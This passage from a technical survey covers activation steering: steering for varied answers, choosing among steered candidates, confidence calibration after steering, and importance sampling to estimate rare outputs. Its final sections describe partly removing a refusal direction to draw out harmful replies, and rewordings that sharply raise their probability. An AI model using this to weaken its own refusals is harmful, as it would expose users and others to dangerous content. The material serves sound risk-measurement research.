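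Ho Khanh and colleagues used small steering vectors in their experiments. The squared length of each vector was C|h_i|/1,536, with C equal to 1 or 10. For a state of length 100, this gives a vector of length 0.26 or 0.81, less than 1% of the state's length. The team applied the vectors at the last layer, so, apart from normalisation, each sample received a fixed bonus or penalty for each word until the next pause. Such an edit can change a sample's line of reasoning only by changing which words the model chooses.

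The experiments used two Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters, one specialised in maths, at five temperatures. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so low values concentrate probability on the top tokens. The experiments measured Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N samples was right.

On MATH500 and OlympiadBench (a set of 675 olympiad problems), SPREAD with C = 1 improved Pass@N by about half a percentage point on average. It did better than ordinary sampling in 13 of the 20 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and worse in 7. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, counted the distinct approaches among the answers to each problem. Steering changed the average count by at most 0.12 in either direction on these two benchmarks, so there is little sign that the samples became more varied.

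The gains looked larger on the 30 competition problems of AIME24, averaging about 4 percentage points, or slightly more than one problem. But some of the baseline runs may have used fewer samples than others. For the general Qwen model, the baseline counts of distinct approaches were 6.67 at temperature 1.0, 3.60 at 0.8, 3.37 at 0.6, 6.17 at 0.4 and 2.97 at 0.2, and temperature alone is unlikely to cause such swings. Across both models, six of the ten baseline counts are below 4. In those six settings, SPREAD solved one to three more problems than sampling, while in the other four it solved at most one more.

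Ho Khanh and colleagues also tested volume as a measure of variety. For each question, they drew ten sets of 8 answers from 16 steered ones and found that sets with larger volumes contained more distinct solutions. This supports the measure, but every answer in the test was steered, so the result doesn't show that steering produces more variety than ordinary sampling.

### A different direction for every sample, at every token

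Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, use much larger edits and recompute them at every token. Their method, STARS, solves

maximise log det((H + V)ᵀ(H + V)), with VᵀV = r²I

The condition means that the steering vectors have length r and are at right angles to one another. Mathematicians call the set of all such V a Stiefel manifold. The objective is the logarithm of the squared volume spanned by all the steered states together, and it doesn't include the volumes spanned by smaller subsets. If two steered states pointed in the same direction, the volume would be zero and the logarithm would be minus infinity.

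A full search over this set is too slow to run at every token, so STARS takes one large step instead. It first picks N random directions at right angles to one another and to all the current states, and scales them to length r, which gives V_0. It then moves to V_0 + ηH, because adding part of the current states makes the steered states longer and so increases the volume. The step size is

η = Σ s_i / (2 Σ s_i²), where s_i = σ_i² / (σ_i² + r²)

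and the σ_i are the singular values of H, which measure how far the states extend in each independent direction. Finally, it adjusts the vectors so that they again have length r and stand at right angles, and adds one to each sample. The result comes within about 2% of the full search's objective in about 3% of the time. Since the starting directions are random for each new token, the method doesn't push a sample steadily towards one kind of answer.

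The squared length r² of the steering vectors is C times the square of the largest singular value, where C is 0.1 or 0.5. If 20 states have the same length and nearly the same direction, the vectors are about 1.4 times as long as the states when C = 0.1 and 3.2 times as long when C = 0.5. The model still works with vectors this long because STARS edits only the outputs of the attention heads in one layer. When Zhu and colleagues edited the residual stream of a small Gemma model with C = 0.5, fewer than 30% of its outputs were valid code, and coverage was practically zero.

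The coverage scores come from TestEval, a benchmark in which a model writes 20 tests for each program. Coverage is the share of the program's lines that at least one test runs. Variety is useful in itself here, because a repeated test covers no new lines. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B at temperature 1.0, with two simpler kinds of steering for comparison. The steered rows use the larger setting, 0.5.

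| Method | Valid syntax | Runs without error | Lines covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 18.1% | 11.9% | 60.0% |
| Random vectors | 22.2% | 15.7% | 71.7% |
| Vectors pointing away from the group average | 83.1% | 58.1% | 74.3% |
| STARS | 72.2% | 41.9% | 91.1% |

Part of the improvement over ordinary sampling comes from having more working tests, not more varied ones. On average, about 8 tests ran without error under STARS, compared with only about 2 of the 20 unsteered tests. Pushing each state away from the average (third row) gave about 12 working tests per program, but they covered fewer lines than the 8 from STARS, so the STARS tests must have overlapped less.

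Steering for variety reduced valid syntax more in the Gemma model. At the same settings, its coverage rose from 5.4% to 34.8%, while the share of tests with valid syntax fell from 89.9% to 79.8%. Random vectors reached only 6.5% coverage, so the choice of directions mattered.

Zhu and colleagues also asked models for scientific ideas, four per keyword, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate them from 0 to 10. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at temperature 0.2, STARS raised the score for fluency, which reflects the variety of the ideas, from 2.68 to 5.09 and hardly changed originality, feasibility or clarity. Raising the temperature to 1.0 without steering gave a higher fluency score, 5.42. STARS added only 0.39 at that temperature, so it helps most when the temperature has to stay low for some other reason.

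Neither STARS experiment tested whether more variety leads to more correct answers to problems with a single solution. SPREAD comes closer to testing this, and its gains on the two large benchmarks were small.

### Choosing from a mixed pool

When the correct answer is unknown, someone using these methods still has to choose one candidate. The log-probabilities saved during generation aren't comparable across candidates, because they come from differently steered models.

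In the earlier example with "meeting", "party" and "wedding", the original model gives "wedding" a log-probability of −3.0, while the model steered at α = 4 gives it −0.09. If both models produce "wedding", the pool contains the same text twice with very different scores, but a useful ranking has to give identical texts identical scores.

In longer texts, the effect can be large enough that the ranking mostly sorts the texts by steering strength. If every token is the same three-way choice, the average log-probabilities given earlier, −0.75 per token without steering and −0.31 at α = 4, produce a difference of 8.8 over 20 tokens. A typical strongly steered text then looks about 6,600 times as probable as a typical unsteered one.

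Scoring every candidate with the original model makes the scores comparable, but it also reverses the preference. Samples from α = 4 have an average log-probability of −2.85 per token under the original model, so over 20 tokens they score 42 lower than the unsteered samples. This method penalises an answer for containing what steering was meant to add. A scorer based on something other than probability, such as a proof checker or a reward model, avoids that penalty.

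None of these experiments ranked candidates by the steered model's own likelihood. Liu and colleagues used either one fixed reward model for all strengths or a vote that ignores scores. Ho Khanh and colleagues used no selector, because Pass@N checks every sample against the known answer. Pass@N therefore shows what a perfect selector would achieve, and a real one may do much worse. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GPQA, for example, the reward model's choice from the unsteered pool was right 41.1% of the time, compared with 41.4% for a single answer and 48.5% for a vote. Zhu and colleagues measured the coverage of the whole set of tests and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the ideas.

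With SPREAD or STARS, it would be especially hard to compare candidates by the likelihood the steered model assigns to each one, because every candidate has its own steering vectors and no two scores come from the same distribution. A plain majority vote avoids this problem, but weighting the votes by the steered model's confidence would bring it back.

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) measured the effects of steering and selection separately. They steered GPT-2 towards a topic or sentiment by adjusting its stored attention states with a few gradient steps before each token. They then compared the original and steered models, using either a single sample or the best of several from each. The table shows how often human judges found the intended topic or sentiment.

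| Target and model | Single sample | Best of several |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, original | 11.1% | 15.8% |
| Topic, edited | 46.9% | 51.7% |
| Sentiment, original | 19.3% | 41.5% |
| Sentiment, edited | 39.6% | 73.7% |

For topics, almost all of the improvement came from editing. Selection added less than 5 percentage points to either model. With a success rate of 11.1%, a perfect selector would reach 21% with just two samples, so selection by topic score must often have missed suitable texts. For sentiment, editing and selection were about equally effective alone and much more effective together. Selection also restored some of the fluency lost through the sentiment edit. Human fluency ratings fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5 with editing alone, but only to 3.29 with both.

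Dathathri and colleagues discarded repetitive samples and then chose the remaining sample that best matched the target according to the attribute model that had guided the edit. For topics, the score is the total probability that GPT-2 gives to a list of topic words at each step. For sentiment, it comes from a small classifier applied to GPT-2's internal states. Neither score is the likelihood of the text, but both depend on GPT-2's computations, so leaving the edit on while scoring would change them. All the samples in a pool had the same type and strength of edit, so the ranking didn't have to compare scores across strengths.

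## Confidence and calibration after steering

A search that discards doubtful answers, or a vote that weights answers unequally, needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. Most systems use the model's confidence as this estimate. But researchers use "confidence" for several quantities, and steering can change one without changing another.

### Answer probability, stated confidence and agreement

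When a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the probability it gave to the token "B" is one measure of its confidence. For a longer answer, the corresponding measure is the sequence log-probability, which beam search and best-first search also use.

We can also ask the model how sure it is, and it might write "90". The model generates that number like any other text, so the number doesn't have to match the probability of "B".

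Another way to estimate confidence is to draw many answers to the same question and measure how far they agree. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda et al., 2025) uses a separate network to rate how similar two answers are, so that different wordings of one answer count as agreement. Steering can change agreement even when it adds no knowledge. In the earlier example with "meeting", "party" and "wedding", two independent draws give the same word 56% of the time without steering, 36% at α = 1 and 84% at α = 4.

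### How to measure calibration

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c in an answer and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

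Brier = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Lower values are better for both, and some papers multiply them by 100. The table compares ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers, six of which are right.

| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to five answers (three right), 0.6 to the other five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| 0.6 to all ten | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.7 to the six right answers, 0.5 to the four wrong ones | 0.38 | 0.154 |

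Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between answers. The last row has the worst calibration error, yet a search using its confidence values would always rank a right answer above a wrong one. Calibration matters when a program compares confidence with a fixed threshold, but a search that only ranks candidates just needs them in the right order. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

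### Steering the confidence a model states

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used steering to make models state better-calibrated confidence. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths problems. Before steering, the probability of the answer token was very poorly calibrated, with errors of 68.4, 73.5 and 75.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Stated confidence was better calibrated but still poor, with errors of 14.9, 35.1 and 36.0.

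To build the steering vector, the researchers asked the model for its confidence on each question under eleven prompts, ranging from cautious to certain. For each question, they took the model's average internal state when it stated more than 75% and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%, then averaged these differences over all the questions. Adding the vector to Llama's internal state at strength 0.75 raised its average stated confidence on the maths problems from 45% to 86%, and a strength of −0.75 lowered it to 18%.

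A single strength would push every question in the same direction, including those on which the model was already too cautious. Miao and Ungar therefore chose a strength for each question, in two stages:

1. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state, estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. It reads the state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. This estimate becomes the target.
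2. On a separate set of questions, the researchers tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and recorded the average confidence the model stated at each. This gives a curve from strength to stated confidence. Reading the curve backwards gives the strength that produces a desired confidence on average.

With the Llama averages, for example, a target of 71% calls for a strength of 0.5, and a target of 29% calls for −0.5.

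The calibration error of stated confidence fell to 3.7 for Llama, 3.3 for Mistral and 10.7 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to seven-fold improvement, but their figures give 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4 times. Each stated confidence was an average over 50 steered replies, so the confidence from a single reply would be noisier.

In this method, all the information about whether the answer is right comes from the probe. Steering makes the model's stated confidence reflect the probe's estimate, which is useful for a human reader, but a program could use the probe's output directly. The model was steered only while it rated its confidence, and it solved the problems in a separate, unsteered run. When Miao and Ungar steered a model that had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one reply, its accuracy fell further the more they moved its stated confidence.

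In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They tested two 3-billion-parameter models on three sets of factual questions. The model answered each question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the model was confident in a wrong answer, they replaced that answer in the prompt with the correct one and recorded how the internal states differed. They picked the ten components that contributed most to the inflated rating and subtracted α times the average difference from each one's output at the last position before the rating.

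The table shows the calibration error, here on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Model and questions | No steering | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.245 | 0.111 | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.188 | 0.197 | 0.217 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.295 | 0.141 | 0.103 | 0.142 | 0.201 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.338 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
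| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.318 | 0.145 | 0.088 | 0.091 | 0.089 |

Calibration is best at a moderate strength of 0.5 or 0.6 in five of the six rows, although the last row is almost flat from 0.6 onwards. In the remaining row, Llama on MMLU, calibration was still improving at 0.8. Zhao and colleagues, who tried strengths up to 1, count four rows where a moderate strength is best.

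For Llama on PopQA, the best strength depends on the measure. Increasing the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same, so the stated confidences probably became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones, as in the example where every answer gets a confidence of 0.6.

A control experiment on Qwen with PopQA questions suggests why. Replacing the model's wrong answer with a different, plausible wrong answer reduced the model's preference for high ratings almost as much as replacing it with the correct one. The vector therefore seems to represent the model's commitment to its own answer, whether or not that answer is right, so subtracting it should lower confidence in both right and wrong answers.

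If so, a simple correction of the final numbers might work as well. Platt scaling, for instance, uses questions with known answers to fit an S-shaped curve that maps stated confidence to accuracy. Zhao and colleagues compared it with steering in four settings, and Platt scaling left a smaller error in each. Its errors ranged from 0.008 to 0.036, compared with 0.020 to 0.103 for the best steering. They present steering as evidence about how the model produces its ratings, not as a better calibration method.

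Neither experiment shows how steering affects a search. In both, the model's answers and their token probabilities came from an unsteered run, so steering would not have changed a beam search over those answers.

### Token probabilities before and after steering

A few studies measure the calibration of token probabilities with and without an activation intervention. The most direct is Nikas, Subramani and Mueller's *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026). They built steering vectors from pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and one reworded to remove the ambiguity, and steered towards ambiguity to make models less overconfident.

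Confidence on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions, was measured as the length-normalised probability of the whole answer, the same kind of score that a search uses. Steering reduced the calibration error of Llama-3.3-70B from 0.543 to 0.458, using a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that doesn't depend on the choice of bins. But the answers got worse, with their word-overlap score falling from 0.554 to 0.504. The chosen steering vector was twice as long as the model's average internal state. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the AmbigQA calibration error to 0.127. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, steering barely improved calibration.

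A sentiment vector and 20 random vectors had little effect on calibration. This is somewhat reassuring for people who steer for other reasons, but for the sentiment vector, Nikas and colleagues picked the strength that gave the most useful confidence scores. Picking a strength for its effect on sentiment may give worse calibration.

Disabling parts of a model can also reduce overconfidence. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted a model's answers by whether they were right and whether their probability was at least 0.5. They identified attention heads that supported confident wrong answers, along with heads that did not contribute to confident right ones, and disabled the six to eight most influential. This improved the calibration of answer probabilities on five multiple-choice benchmarks and kept accuracy about the same. An edit chosen to improve calibration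 can therefore make a model's probabilities more reliable, at least when the answer is a single letter.

Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads and is designed to make answers more truthful, had mixed effects on calibration. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) compares it with the paper's own method, which corrects the output probabilities instead. The table gives the calibration error of the answer probabilities, out of 100, without and with the intervention.

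| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-7B | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 8.58 → 26.01 | 4.84 → 14.67 | 6.20 → 18.80 | 3.03 |
| HellaSwag | 32.88 → 12.18 | 28.51 → 10.56 | 29.48 → 10.92 | 0.37 |
| OpenBookQA | 11.40 → 11.40 | 17.64 → 17.64 | 17.12 → 17.12 | 1.00 |
| Math-MC | 20.16 → 75.94 | 5.12 → 19.29 | 13.11 → 49.39 | 3.77 |

The reported figures are weak evidence that the intervention harms or improves calibration. Calibration got much worse on two benchmarks and much better on another, but on each benchmark the error changed by the same factor for all three models, to two decimal places. Separate measurements would rarely agree so closely, so some of these figures probably don't come from separate runs.

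All these tests use short answers. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how steering changes the calibration of scores for long texts, such as proofs or chains of reasoning, where search depends most on those scores.

### Entropy calibration and longer texts

Unlike the usual definition of calibration, the one studied in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) doesn't require a single right answer, so it can be applied to long texts, which often have none. A model is entropy calibrated if its entropy, the average of −log p over text it writes itself, equals its log loss, the average of −log p over text that people wrote. If entropy is higher than log loss, the model is less certain than it should be and its text tends to become incoherent. If entropy is lower, the model is overconfident and tends to repeat itself.

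The three-word example shows how steering can disturb this balance. The table gives both quantities per word, assuming the original model is a perfect model of real text.

| α | Entropy of the steered model's own text | Log loss on real text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.96 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.71 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 4.44 | −4.1 |

Weak steering spreads probability over more words, which makes the model slightly underconfident, while strong steering makes it extremely overconfident. In this example, each word is chosen independently, so the error is the same at every position. In a real model, each word also affects the ones after it.

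Cao and colleagues measured how entropy changes as unsteered models generate text. They had models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters, each continue 5,000 Wikipedia passages, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly at later positions, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. Models continue only human text during training, but they continue their own output when they generate, and one odd token can make everything after it less predictable.

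An earlier theorem, which they quote, limits how large the gap can get. If the model differs from the real distribution by ε, measured as the average difference in log-probability over real text, then the entropy at step t can differ from the log loss by as much as

ε + √(εt)

With ε = 0.04, for example, the limit is 2.04 at step 100 and 4.04 at step 400. Larger models also have this problem. On stories and Wikipedia text, calibration improved so slowly with model size that, at a typical rate, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. It improved faster on code. Lowering the temperature or training a model to follow instructions reduces entropy but raises the log loss, and the largest instruction-trained models end up with too little entropy.

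Nobody appears to have measured entropy calibration in a steered model, so what follows is inference. Steering at every token moves each prediction away from the distribution the model learned, which increases ε, and the model then continues text that earlier edits have already affected. If steering quadrupled ε, the part of the limit that grows with length would double. The actual gap could widen in either direction, since steering might make the text incoherent and raise the model's entropy, or make it repetitive and lower the entropy.

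Measurements of text quality are consistent with this but don't establish it. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B away from toxic text. Steering a fifth of the tokens raised perplexity from 23.0 to 27.2, steering half raised it to 33.5, and steering all of them raised it to 48.6. The repetition score for three-word sequences rose from 0.01 to 0.12. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a related kind of vector made text less fluent when applied over several generation steps. Neither result separates the damage done by each edit from the damage that builds up between edits.

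A direct test would plot the steered model's entropy at each position of its own text and its log loss at the same positions of human text. If errors accumulate, the gap between the curves should grow faster with steering than without. For a model steered towards weddings, human text about weddings would be a fairer reference than text about tax law, which the model is supposed to predict less well.

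### Thresholds and vote weights set on the original model

Suppose a program accepts an answer only if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.8, and the original model is well calibrated, so answers at the threshold are right 80% of the time. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of the chosen answer, whether or not it is right, an answer with an original probability of 0.60 now reaches 0.80 and passes, although it is still right only 60% of the time. If steering instead subtracts 1, an answer needs an original probability of 0.92 to pass, and the program rejects many good ones.

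The threshold therefore needs to be reset on answers from the steered model, and again whenever the strength changes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in their simple model, most token probabilities rise and then fall as α grows, so a correction fitted at one strength can even have the wrong sign at another. Platt scaling needs only a set of questions with known answers, but it can't repair a ranking, because it preserves the order of the scores. When Nikas and colleagues refitted such corrections after steering, steering no longer made the answer probabilities more useful for decisions in six of their seven models.

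Vote weights based on probability have a similar problem. Fadeeva and colleagues use beam search to find M different answers b_1 to b_M and give each the weight

w_i = p(b_i) / Σ p(b_j)

The uncertainty of a chosen answer y is then the weighted disagreement with it,

U(y) = Σ w_i (1 − s(b_i, y))

where s is the similarity of two answers, from 0 to 1. Suppose that a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and the beam returns "Canberra" with probability 0.40, "Canberra, Australia" with 0.20, "Sydney" with 0.15 and "Melbourne" with 0.05. The weights are 0.50, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.06. If the two correct wordings have similarity 1 and the other answers have similarity 0 to them, the uncertainty of "Canberra" is 0.25.

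Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-probability of "Sydney" relative to the other texts. The uncertainty of "Canberra" then rises to 0.43, and "Sydney" becomes the single most probable text. The correct answer still wins a weighted vote with 57%, because the vote counts its two wordings together. If steering instead adds 0.1 to the log-probability of every token, the weight of a twelve-token answer relative to a two-token one rises by a factor of 2.7.

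Without steering, the beam weights work well for short answers. Random sampling wastes 30 to 50% of its draws on duplicates when answers are two to four tokens long. Replacing samples with weighted beams made the uncertainty score better at picking out poor answers, on average across six question-answering datasets, for all six models, though the difference was negligible for one. The advantage disappeared when answers reached about seven tokens.

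Fadeeva and colleagues also prove that the beam estimate has a smaller error than one based on M random samples whenever the beam holds more than 1 − 1/(2√M) of the total probability. For ten answers, the threshold is about 84%. About 23% of the trivia questions they checked met this condition, but the beam estimate was often more accurate even below the threshold.

The proof measures error against the disagreement we would find by drawing unlimited samples from the same model, not against the truth. It therefore applies to a steered model too, but describes only that model's own distribution. Strong steering can make the condition easier to meet by concentrating probability on a few answers. The estimate then measures the steered model's certainty more accurately, even if steering has made that certainty a worse guide to whether the answer is right.

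## Using a steered model to measure rare outputs of the original model

Steering changes a model's probabilities, which causes errors when a search ranks answers by them. The same change is useful if we also know the original model's probability for each answer. Dividing that probability by the steered model's corrects for steering, so we can use the steered model to measure how often the original model gives a very rare kind of answer.

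### Reweighting samples from the steered model

Let μ be the probability that the original model p gives a reply of some kind, such as a harmful one. Let h(x) be 1 if reply x is of that kind and 0 otherwise, and let q be the steered model. Then

μ = Σ p(x) h(x)

= Σ q(x) [p(x) / q(x)] h(x)

= the average of w(x) h(x) over replies drawn from q, where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

This method is importance sampling, and w(x) is the importance weight. We draw replies from the steered model, run the original model once over each to get p(x), and average the weights, counting each reply of the wrong kind as zero.

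The second line divides by q(x), so the steered model must give a non-zero probability to every reply of interest that the original model can produce. Softmax never gives a token zero probability, so steering alone doesn't break this condition. But top-k or top-p sampling from the steered model breaks the condition by excluding every reply that contains a cut token. The estimate then stays too low however many samples we draw.

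In the earlier example with "meeting", "party" and "wedding", the original model picks "wedding" 5% of the time, and the model steered at α = 2 picks it 52% of the time. Each "wedding" from the steered model has a weight of 0.05/0.52, or just under 0.1, so the expected average is 0.05, which matches the original model's probability. To get a standard error of a tenth of the true value, we need about 1,900 draws from the original model but only 93 from the steered one.

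### Harmful replies from models that usually refuse

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied this to five models trained to refuse harmful requests. The models received 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no tricks to get around the safety training, and a separate judge model decided which replies were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful reply with greedy decoding, and the share that led to at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random samples.

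| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To make harmful replies more common, Angell and colleagues steered each model by partly removing an internal direction associated with refusal. They drew 1,000 steered replies per request and compared the reweighted estimates with estimates from 10,000 samples of the original model. The two agreed for most requests. Across their experiments, they report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

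The comparison is less informative for the rarest replies because the brute-force figures are noisy. If the probability of a harmful reply is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 replies contains about ten harmful ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018. The comparison also leaves out requests for which brute force found no harmful replies. If the true probability is 1 in 50,000, brute force finds a harmful reply in about 18% of runs. Its estimate in those runs is at least five times too high, so a correct importance-sampling estimate would look too low.

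Both methods also use the same judge, so comparing them can't reveal the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a true risk of 1 in 10,000 looks eleven times as large under either method.

A second set of experiments measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each trait, the researchers used 20 harmless but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. This time they added a steering vector for the trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions.

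### Choosing how to steer

Stronger steering produces more of the replies we want to count, but it also makes their weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues tuned three settings to balance the two:

- Strength is how much of the refusal direction they remove, or α when they add a vector.
- Mixing draws each token from the original model with probability m and from the steered model otherwise.
- Switching lets the steered model write the first t tokens and the original model write the rest.

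With mixing, a token's probability is at least m times its original probability, so each token can multiply the weight by at most 1/m. For m = 0.1, the limit is 10 for one token but 10²⁰ for 20 tokens, which is too high to be useful in practice. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole reply, with probability m of choosing the original, would limit the entire reply's weight to 1/m. This requires q(x) to be the average of the reply's probabilities under the two models, weighted by the chance of choosing each.

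If steering is switched off after the first t tokens, the original model supplies both p and q for the later tokens, so their probabilities cancel and only the first t tokens affect the weight. The cancellation is exact only if the original model processes those first t tokens again. If the program reuses the internal states it stored during steering, the rest of the reply comes from neither the original model nor the steered one.

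To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues started from the ideal sampler, which is the original model restricted to harmful replies:

q*(x) = p(x) h(x) / μ

Every reply drawn from q* would have weight μ, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But we can't build q* without a practical way to sample only the harmful replies that the original model would write. The next best choice is the steered model closest to q* in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities over replies drawn from q*. This is the steered model that gives those harmful replies the highest average log-probability.

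Such replies are scarce, so the researchers estimated that average by importance sampling as well. They generated k replies with randomly chosen settings and selected the combination φ that minimised

L(φ) = −(1/k) Σ w(x_i) h(x_i) log q_φ(x_i)

Here w is the original probability divided by the probability under the random mix of settings. This is the cross-entropy method. Testing another combination takes little compute because it requires one pass over each stored reply, without generating new text. Very strong steering may produce many harmful replies that the original model would practically never write, but these have tiny weights, so making them more likely barely improves the score.

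The researchers searched for the best combination on 10% of the requests, then applied it to all of them. With 500 samples per request, this combination had a lower error on every model than the other strengths they tried. Choosing separately for each request might reduce the error further, since the best strength depends on the prompt.

### Why it helps to steer only the opening

Changes in log-probability add up over a text, so the weights of long replies can differ enormously. Suppose that replies from the steered model have a log-probability that is on average 0.02 per token higher under that model than under the original. Over 200 tokens, the gap is 4. Weights must average 1 over all steered replies, so if their logarithms follow a normal distribution, the variance of the logarithms is twice the gap, or 8. The effective share of the samples is then

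(average weight)² / (average squared weight) = exp(−8) ≈ 0.03%

A thousand steered replies are equivalent to about a third of one independent sample from the original model. If we steer only the first 20 tokens, the gap is 0.4, the variance is 0.8, and the effective share is exp(−0.8), or 45%. A thousand replies are then equivalent to about 450 independent samples.

A gap of 0.02 per token is small. In the three-word example at α = 1, if the same choice repeats at every position, the exact effective share falls from 72% for one word to 3.5% for ten and 0.12% for twenty.

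For a rare event, however, the weights of replies outside the event don't matter, because those replies count as zero. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the variance of the estimate, relative to μ²:

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

N is the number of samples, r is the share of steered replies that belong to the event, and D measures how much the weights vary within the event. D equals (1 / effective share within the event) − 1, which is zero when all those weights are equal.

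Suppose one in 10,000 of the original model's replies is harmful, and half of the steered model's are. The table shows how many replies we need for a standard error of 10%, if the weights of harmful replies vary as much as in the calculation above.

| Replies come from | Replies needed |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1,000,000 |
| Steered model, all harmful replies with equal weight | 100 |
| Steered model for 20 tokens, then original | 350 |
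| Steered model for all 200 tokens | 596,000 |

Steering all 200 tokens loses almost all of the advantage over direct sampling. Switching to the original model partway through a reply has a drawback too, because that model may return to a refusal. But even if these refusals cut the share of harmful replies from 50% to 10%, we would need only about 2,100 replies.

Uneven weights usually make an estimate too low. When the logs of the weights have a variance of 8, the median weight is 2% of the average, and the average depends on a few very large weights that a small batch will probably miss. The batch may still look consistent. Yang and colleagues warn that the effective share computed from a batch can stay high even when the sampler has missed a whole group of relevant replies.

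Their experiments tested steered samplers on short texts of different lengths, estimating the probability that a given token appears anywhere in the text. Some of these events were as rare as one in a billion. They could check the estimates because adding up the model's next-token probabilities gives a precise reference even when the token never appears. For one sampler, they used the cross-entropy method to find a vector to add at every layer. This sampler was substantially more efficient than direct sampling on some shorter texts, but had no measurable advantage on 50-token texts from GPT-2.

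Optimising the vector with gradients worked better, but as accuracy targets became stricter, its advantage shrank faster than that of the paper's own method, Iterative Unalignment. This method retrains the original model to produce the event more often while penalising departures from the original probabilities. For events with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it needed about 1,100 samples of 50 tokens to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 92 million for direct sampling.

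Yang and colleagues tested steered samplers, but only ones that stayed steered to the end of the text. They excluded Angell and colleagues' method because it needs examples of the behaviour to build a vector and hits to tune the settings. They also point out that the method's lowest non-zero reference value was 1 in 10,000. The need for examples is a weaker objection for the refusal direction, which comes from requests rather than harmful replies, but the tuning still needs some hits.

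Retraining requires 38,400 training texts for each event. In one set of events, it saved computing time only for probabilities of about 1 in 30,000 or lower. For a probability of 1 in 400, it took about 60 times as much computing time as direct sampling.

### From single requests to unseen ones

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to study how the wording of a request affects the probability of a harmful reply. They had the language model Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and found that a harmless-looking change in wording can shift this probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, rewording raised the estimated probability for Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

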